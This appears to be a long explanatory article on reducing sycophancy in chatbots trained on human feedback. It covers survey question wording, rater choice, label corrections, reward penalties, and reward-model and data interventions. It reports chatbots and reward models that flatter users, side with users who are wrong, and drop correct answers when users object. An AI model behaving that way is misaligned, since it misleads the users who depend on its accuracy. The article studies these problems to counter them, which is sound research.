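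A third question in the same experiment, whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, is more relevant to deference. The item-specific version had a quality of 0.21, lower than the 0.48 for the version that asked whether people agreed that doctors "usually" do this. Saris and colleagues suspect that patients don't know what doctors hide from them. Raters who can't check an answer similarly lack the knowledge they need, and a better scale doesn't provide it.

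Question order can't explain the whole advantage of the item-specific questions about doctors, which came first, when people were fresher. In an experiment about people's jobs, the item-specific questions came later and their quality was still about 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true". Almost all of that gain came from less random error. Acquiescence is a systematic error, so removing it should have reduced the effect of the scale itself, as seemed to happen in the doctor experiment. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that item-specific questions can measure opinions better, but weaker evidence that they do so by removing acquiescence.

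Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, doubt that replacing agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones helps much. They compared the two formats in the 2012 American National Election Studies, using questions about whether ordinary people can influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable and predicted related answers no better, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. They concluded that either agree/disagree questions do little harm or item-specific questions don't fix the problem.

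Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, reviewed 20 experiments, including both of these studies.

| Outcome | Favours item-specific | No consistent difference | Favours agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Less acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 0 |

They recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. The count supports that advice but doesn't measure the size of the gain. In one of the experiments that favoured agree/disagree, *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019), 64 people each answered one of two versions of a questionnaire. The agree/disagree version was more reliable, but neither version was more valid, and people seemed to think harder about the item-specific one.

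The largest comparison found almost no difference between asking how much people liked something (an item-specific question) and asking whether they agreed that they enjoyed it. Hendrich and Thomas (2022), in *Agreeable Research*, surveyed 30,826 people online about everyday preferences, such as drinking Coca-Cola or listening to country music. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers averaged 0.528 for liking and 0.519 for agreement, so the agreement format if anything produced slightly less approval. Hendrich and Thomas suspect that earlier studies confused the effect of the question format with the effect of the scale. In those studies, agreement scales ran from negative to positive, while item-specific scales often ran from nothing to a lot.

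People know whether they like Coca-Cola, so they have little reason to say yes out of habit. Judging a long chatbot answer is harder, so the question format may matter more. Item-specific questions are a reasonable default for paid raters because they were seldom worse in these experiments, but developers shouldn't expect them to remove a large bias. They also take more effort to answer when the options change from question to question, which could discourage ordinary users from responding.

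A scale alone doesn't remove acquiescence bias. When Hill and Roberts asked people in the United States how likely a statement was to be true, from 0 to 100, opposite wordings still produced gaps of 6 to 46 points. "How likely is it that this answer is accurate?" might keep the same bias because it suggests one conclusion. "How accurate or inaccurate is this answer?" would be more neutral.

### Letting raters say they could not check

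On a yes/no form, an answer from a rater who guessed counts the same as one from a rater who looked up the claim. Adding an option such as "I could not check this" would separate some of the guesses from the checked answers. This wording suits feedback better than "not sure" because raters can report what they did without admitting ignorance.

The survey evidence on offering a "don't know" option is mixed. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* argues that without one, people with little information answer more randomly, which moves the results towards 50–50. But in the 2025 repeat of the Hill and Roberts experiment, the gap between answers to opposite wordings on the better survey panel was largest when people could choose "not sure".

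One possible explanation is that the "I could not check this" option attracts doubtful people who would otherwise have said no, while habitual yes-sayers keep saying yes. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters approve of a false answer and 40 reject it. If 10 of the approving raters and 20 of the rejecting ones switch to the new option, 50 yeses and 20 noes remain. The approval rate, counting only yeses and noes, rises from 60% to 71%, even though fewer people approve.

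A developer who discarded the "could not check" labels might therefore make the bias worse. It would be safer to send those answers to someone with more time or knowledge. That costs money, and paid raters might choose "could not check" to avoid difficult work. Developers could detect this by including some answers that are easy to check.

The option can help only with raters who realise they don't know. People who wrongly think they know a subject, like many in the study by de Lima and colleagues, would have little reason to choose it.

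### Choosing better raters

Using better raters may reduce acquiescence more than improving the question's wording. In the 2025 survey experiment, the average gap between responses to opposite wordings was less than half as large on the better panel.

Developers could use panels that verify people's identities and backgrounds, and could include answers of known quality to find raters who approve of everything. They should test specialist knowledge instead of asking about it, since raters can lie about a degree or overestimate what they know. Careful raters will probably acquiesce less, and real specialists will probably also defer less, but both groups can still prefer answers that agree with them.

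Better panels cost more per label, and they don't improve thumbs data, because a company can't choose which users click. Excluding every user who often clicks thumbs-up would also be unwise, since some of them may have received good answers.

### Borrowing from valuation surveys

In valuation surveys, letting people say they support a cause without agreeing to pay the stated price gave modest, uncertain improvements. A feedback form could similarly separate "I liked the tone" from "The claims are right", so that users could say thanks without endorsing the claims.

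Asking about tone and claims separately is the only change of wording that directly addresses a preference for agreement, but it may not help much. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often called the chatbot that took their side "objective" or "fair". If flattery makes an answer seem true, people will approve of its claims as well as its tone. Separate questions would help mainly with raters who can tell that they liked an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. The developer must also keep the two labels apart, because adding them together would reward tone again.

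The most successful fix in valuation surveys was to ask people how certain they were and count an uncertain yes as a no. On a feedback form, that rule could make a familiar falsehood score higher than an accurate correction. Suppose 70% of raters approve of a correction with an unfamiliar explanation, but half of those approvals are uncertain. If 50% approve of a familiar falsehood and only a tenth of those approvals are uncertain, counting uncertain yeses as noes would leave the correction with 35% approval and the falsehood with 45%.

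It would be better to set uncertain answers aside for checking. Developers have an advantage over economists here because they can test how well certainty predicts accuracy on answers whose truth they already know. They shouldn't assume that a confident answer reflects a firm belief. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) found that even people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about topics such as climate change and vaccine side effects often gave a different answer later.

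Economists also tell respondents that their answers will affect a real decision. A chatbot's feedback form could do the same with a line such as "Your rating may be used to train future versions of this chatbot". In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted.

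Telling users how a company uses their ratings could make them rate more carefully, but it could also encourage those who want a more supportive chatbot to vote for one. The economists' argument for expecting honest answers doesn't apply here, because a user who rewards flattery pays nothing and one click among millions hardly affects the model. Telling users is desirable for other reasons, but its effect on sycophancy is unknown.

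### When developers change the form

Researchers have tested changes to the form on other kinds of AI training data. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 online workers labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each worker used one of five randomly assigned forms, all with the same definitions.

One of five forms showed the labels "hate speech" and "offensive language" on a single screen, along with "neither", and let workers tick all that applied. The other four asked about each label on a separate screen, in various orders. Workers labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful with the single screen, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% offensive and 28.2% to 33.5% hateful with separate screens.

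A yes-bias could explain why separate questions produced more positive labels, but workers on the single screen may also have stopped after ticking one box and so given too few. The experiment doesn't show which format's share of positive labels was closer to the truth. It does show that splitting tone and accuracy into separate questions could by itself raise the number of yeses, so a developer shouldn't attribute a difference in approval rates between an old and a new form entirely to the answers being rated.

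The forms also affected the models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained small language models on each form's labels and tested them on labels from all five forms. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels averaged 77% accuracy, with offensive and inoffensive tweets weighted equally, while the others averaged 79% to 80%. For hate speech, the single-screen models did about as well as the rest. No form was clearly best, and Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several forms so that a model doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

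Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question. Their participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Some participants answered "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

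Asking about immediate outcomes made people pay slightly more attention to the points collected along the way. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. Software that learned from the choices found near-optimal routes more often with either new question than with the neutral one, provided it assumed people were judging by the criterion in the question.

There were only nine people per version. A second experiment added tunnels to the grid that moved the vehicle to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it collected, but its only statistically clear effect was to make them judge the quality of the decisions instead. A developer who changes "Do you like this answer?" to "Is this answer accurate?" should therefore check what raters are actually judging.

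Training people to judge by a particular rule had larger effects than rewording the question. But when participants learned a demanding rule in one game and had to apply it in another, the training didn't make their choices follow the rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the participants were tired. Long instructions for raters of chatbot answers could fail in the same way.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

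One form of valuation has already been used in chatbot training. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), five labellers compared pairs of chatbot answers more than 25,000 times. They chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In some cases, they compared the improvement with a reference improvement instead of putting a price on it.

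Whitfill and Slocum wanted to record how much each difference matters. Suppose one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt but has slightly clumsier style on two others. It loses two to one if every comparison counts equally, but wins easily if comparisons are weighted by what labellers would pay, say $100 to avoid the error and 20 cents for each improvement in style.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these amounts and another on the choices alone, then tested both on new pairs.

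| | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the labellers' choice | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Matched when the main difference was substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Matched when the main difference was style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The amounts shifted the model's attention from style to substance, which could help against flattery that relies mainly on a pleasant tone. But Whitfill and Slocum did not measure sycophancy. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the scores were nearly equal at 33.3% and 33.7%.

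The method avoids the classic form of yea-saying because labellers name their own amount instead of accepting or refusing a stated price. It still doesn't avoid deference or a preference for agreement. A labeller who believes a false medical claim might offer a large sum to keep it, and the training would give that mistake extra weight.

Labellers reported needing only about 6% to 10% more time per item. But nobody paid the stated amounts, and the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set that Whitfill and Slocum used to check consistency. Ordinary users would probably find it odd to put a price on a chatbot's reply.

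### A form worth testing

A form for paid raters could combine several of these remedies in three questions:

1. "Did you like the tone of this answer?" (yes / no)
2. "Which is more likely to be true?" (the factual claims are correct / at least one factual claim is wrong / I could not check)
3. "What is your judgement based on?" (I looked it up / I already knew / it sounded right or wrong)

Half the raters would see the statement about correct claims first, and the other half would see the statement about a wrong claim first. The last question is meant to catch deference by letting the developer set aside verdicts based only on how the answer sounded. Approving and disapproving should take equal effort. Asking for reasons only after a thumbs-down could discourage criticism, as extra typing did in the study by Beck and colleagues.

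Ordinary users would rarely answer three questions. A company could instead show a random sample of them one follow-up question after a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, asking whether they were judging the information, the tone or the conversation as a whole. The answers wouldn't correct everyone else's ratings, but they would show roughly how many of those ratings were about accuracy.

Even a well-designed form can't show raters whether a claim is true. To defer less, they probably need time to check, access to sources and knowledge of the subject. Paying them by the hour instead of by the item would remove one reason to hurry. These are proposals too, and they would make each label considerably more expensive.

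The most promising way to reduce approval that comes from a preference for agreement is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. An outsider is less likely to share the user's mistaken belief and isn't the one being praised. But the idea that users' own ratings produce more sycophantic models is still untested, and people who only imagined themselves in a dispute also liked replies that took their side. Outsiders might therefore need to see the answer as part of a third party's conversation, with instructions to judge whether it served that person well. Companies would also need users' permission to show their conversations to outsiders, or would have to rely on prompts written for the purpose.

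## Can the bias be removed after the labels are collected?

A company that already has millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't reword the question its raters answered. It can still try to correct the labels statistically or adjust the reward it derives from them, but both methods need more information than the number of yeses.

Suppose 76% of an answer's ratings are yeses. The formula for undeserved approval, approval = a + (1 − a) × q, gives 76% if the careful approval rate q is 76% and the yes-bias a is 0, if q is 70% and a is 0.2, or if q is 50% and a is 0.52. More ratings of the same sort would only measure the 76% more precisely. Rebalancing the total weight of yeses and noes, as developers do with KTO, doesn't help either, because it treats every yes alike.

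Labels collected with the question worded the opposite way can reveal acquiescence, and answers that an expert has checked can reveal undeserved approval whatever its cause. Asking a rater the same question twice exposes carelessness but not acquiescence, because someone who says yes to everything is consistent. Developers tend to test a reward model on labels they held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that if the same group of raters supplied both sets, the test can't detect a bias that those raters share.

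### The midpoint between two wordings

For surveys that used both wordings, Hill and Roberts propose a simple correction. They assume that acquiescence shifts a person's answer by the same amount, δ, under either wording:

- usual wording: Y = Y* + δ
- reversed wording: Y = Y* − δ

Y* is the answer a person would give without acquiescence. Y is 1 for approval under either wording, so a no to "Does this answer contain a factual mistake?" counts as 1. The fitted regression is Y = α + βD + error, where D is 1 for the usual wording and −1 for the reversed one. If equal numbers of people see each wording, α is the midpoint between the two approval rates and β is half the gap between them.

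In a hypothetical case, this changes which answers look better.

| | Flattering answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, usual wording | 82% | 74% |
| Approval, reversed wording | 50% | 62% |
| Midpoint (α) | 66% | 68% |
| Half the gap (β) | 16 points | 6 points |

Flattering answers lead by 8 points under the usual wording alone, but correcting answers lead by 2 points when the midpoints are compared. About 200 ratings of each kind of answer are enough to distinguish the 8-point lead from chance, while the 2-point lead requires about 2,000 ratings of each kind under each wording.

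Both wordings must also count equally. If a company showed the reversed question to only a tenth of its raters, a plain average for the flattering answers would be 79%. Hill and Roberts's method can weight the responses so that each wording makes up half the total, though this makes the estimate noisier.

### What the midpoint assumes

The correction depends on how many of the people who would say yes to both wordings sincerely approve. For the flattering answers, 50% of raters approve even under the reversed wording, and 18% disapprove even under the usual one. If nobody says no to both, the remaining 32% would say yes to both. Taking the midpoint assumes that half of them sincerely approve, which gives 50 + 16 = 66%.

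The raters who say yes to both might instead have the same mix of opinions as everybody else. Among the raters who answer consistently, 50 out of 68 (74%) approve of the flattering answers and 62 out of 88 (70%) approve of the correcting answers, which puts flattery ahead again on the same data. Without an assumption about the raters who say yes to both, careful approval could be anywhere from 50% to 82% for flattery and from 62% to 74% for corrections. A developer could narrow these ranges by asking some of the same raters to judge again with more time and access to sources.

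Symmetry can also fail if asking about mistakes sends raters looking for them, which would lower approval under the reversed wording for reasons unrelated to acquiescence. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that they haven't tested the symmetry assumption, and recommend also reporting the results for each wording separately.

### Lenient and strict raters

When several people rate comparable answers, a developer can estimate how lenient each of them is. The simplest model gives every rater an intercept, a number added to all of that rater's scores:

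log-odds of a yes = quality of the answer + leniency of the rater.

If one rater approves of 90% of answers and another approves of 60% of similar ones, their log-odds of approving are about 2.2 and 0.4. The model attributes the difference of 1.8 to leniency, so it treats a yes from the stricter rater as stronger evidence of quality. Exam researchers use a version called the many-facet Rasch model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that this version separates an examiner's severity from the student's ability and the difficulty of the task. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used a similar model to place nine language models on a scale built from human ratings of hate speech. All nine applied the hate-speech labels more readily than the median human did.

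Differences between raters can be larger than the differences a developer wants to measure. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent over many fortnights. The fortnight alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while fortnight and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Reviewers differed mostly on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and hardly at all on events, such as whether the video froze. Adjusting for each reviewer with a single leniency figure would therefore correct some scores too much and others too little. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends having two people rate part of every batch to compare their leniency on the same material.

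A rater intercept can't correct a bias that everybody shares, because it measures leniency only relative to other raters. It also works only if a lenient rater is equally lenient towards flattery and corrections. In thumbs data, users rate their own conversations, so somebody who always clicks thumbs-up may be easy to please or may have received good answers.

### Modelling the wrong labels

Economists have a method that allows for errors in both directions. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied yes/no data in which some answers are in the wrong category. Applied to feedback, their model is

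chance of a yes = a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁) × F(x).

Here a₀ is the chance that a deserved no becomes a yes, and a₁ is the chance that a deserved yes becomes a no. F(x) is the chance that a careful rater would approve of an answer with features x, such as its accuracy and length. Hausman and colleagues showed that standard methods, which ignore the errors, give wrong estimates of how the features affect approval, and that a modified method can correct those estimates.

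Researchers can use the model to estimate the error rates without any checked answers by looking at how often raters approve of the best and worst answers. As answers get worse, F(x) approaches 0, but the share of yeses levels off at a₀. If the worst answers still get 20% approval, a₀ is about 0.2. However, some of those yeses may be sincere, a doubt that also applies to the similar fat tail economists see in price surveys. The estimate also depends on the shape chosen for F and on having very good and very bad answers in the data.

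If the errors are unrelated to the features, they shrink every effect in the same proportion. With a₀ at 0.2 and a₁ at 0.05, a change that raises careful approval by 20 points raises observed approval by 15. But if flattery attracts undeserved yeses, the basic model overestimates the quality of flattering answers. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* derives the distortion that occurs when errors depend on the features, but a developer would still have to find out how often labels are wrong for each kind of answer.

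Checked answers can provide those rates. In the earlier example of a response-dependent yes-bias, the agreeing answer had 75% approval and the correction 73%. Suppose experts identify bad answers of both kinds and find that raters approved 50% of the bad agreeing answers (a = 0.5) and 10% of the bad corrections (a = 0.1). If there are no undeserved noes, q = (approval − a) / (1 − a), which gives 50% for the agreeing answer and 70% for the correction. With only 100 bad agreeing answers, q for the agreeing answer could be anywhere from about 38% to 58%, still well below the correction's 70%.

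This correction works whether the undeserved yeses come from acquiescence, deference or a preference for agreement, but representative mistakes are hard to find. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study accepted a far larger share of the hard errors in emissions figures than of the simple ones. Simple errors are the cheapest to have experts check, but a correction based on them would be too small for the answers that mislead raters most.

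### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Instead of repairing the labels, a developer can subtract something from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Let A be 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

corrected reward = r − λA, where λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}.

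The numbers m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, m₁ was about 1,808, m₀ was about 1,480, and β was 10, so λ is 0.02. This value cancels the agreeing answer's 2-point lead in approval, so its share stays at 50% after training instead of rising to 55%.

The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of different agreeing answers, or of different answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, the one trained with the penalty is closest to what training would have produced without it. But the penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, whereas accurate labels would have reduced it. The uniform yes-bias only weakens that reduction, so λ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

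Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single value for all false claims. This would keep agreement steady on average, but agreement could still rise on some prompts. They did not test either version in training. Both require reliably detecting agreement and knowing that the user's claim is false. Users often imply their opinions without stating them, and a model in training could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

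A developer who can't tell true claims from false ones might penalise all agreement. The next example uses a penalty of 0.3, β = 10 and a model that initially agrees half the time.

| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for agreeing | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Reward for disagreeing | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Agreement after training, no penalty | 55% | 92% |
| Agreement after training, with penalty | 6% | 38% |

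The penalty nearly eliminates agreement with the false claim, but the model now disputes the true one 62% of the time.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) detected sycophancy with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's sycophancy score from the reward. When they trained the probe only on opinion questions, where every agreement counted as sycophantic, it learned to penalise any agreement. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the model were both wrong.

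They tested the penalty by having a model comment on 300 poems and picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments for each. Picking from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user claimed to like the poem when the original reward was used, but less when the penalty was added. This is encouraging, but an opinion of a poem is neither true nor false, so the test can't show whether the model would still confirm correct claims.

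### Removing agreement from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to erase the information about agreement inside the reward model. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged these lists over answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, subtracted the average over answers that disagreed, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction p that stands for agreement. They then removed that component from every answer:

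h_new = h − (p · h)p.

The same technique nearly eliminated the lower scores reward models gave to correct answers worded with doubt. Its results for sycophancy were much less consistent. The table shows averages over four sets of questions. The "wrong user" columns cover questions the reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, and the "right user" columns cover questions it got wrong without one.

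| Reward model | Sided with wrong user, before | After | Sided with right user, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

For every reward model, helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement. The averages also obscure a failure on school mathematics problems, where the AllenAI model sided with wrong users 76% of the time before the change and 89% afterwards.

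This method inevitably loses some helpful agreement, because p separates agreement from disagreement, not mistaken agreement from justified agreement. A user's suggestion is also evidence, and a reward model that ignored it would gain nothing when users supply knowledge it lacks. Fein and colleagues looked for a simple signal that separates mistaken from justified agreement, but classifiers applied to the reward models' activity scored only between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even the scores above 0.5 give little reason to think that removing a single direction could solve the problem.

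### Reweighting by whether the user was right

A model could also learn from its training data to distinguish justified agreement from mistaken agreement. After auditing preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting examples by whether the user's claim was valid, then reweighting them so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where users need correction.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a more and a less agreeable reply. The user is right in 800 of them, and the agreeable reply wins 65% of those. The user is wrong in the other 200, and the agreeable reply wins 45%. It wins 61% overall, so a reward model that can't tell the two situations apart learns to favour agreement. Giving both groups equal total weight lowers the figure to 55%, so the model still favours agreement, but less strongly. The reweighting also makes errors on false claims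 count for more in training, which increases the pressure on the model to learn the distinction.

Reweighting helps only if raters judged the false claims well. If the agreeable reply had won 70% of those comparisons, giving them more weight would strengthen the pressure to agree, and the developer would need new labels. This is a practical concern because Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Weights chosen for one dataset may also not suit another. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the lead of more agreeable replies grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

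Sorting a large dataset requires an AI judge. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples. That is accurate enough to find broad patterns, but the judge would still put many examples in the wrong group. They did not test reweighting.

Data can also pass such an audit and still make a model sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model with openly available training data. After training on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies, the model abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when the user objected, up from 12%. Yet in pairs where only one reply endorsed the user's premise, the data favoured that reply 10.6% of the time when the premise was false and 87.3% when it was true.

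Most of the increase came from pairs in which a large model had written every preferred reply and a small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to objections. Correcting for a yes-bias would not have changed these pairs, because the developers had labelled the large model's replies as better without asking anyone to judge them. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%, so the trained model seems to have learned the general difference between the two models' replies. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not help, because many pairs each contributed a little to the effect. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.
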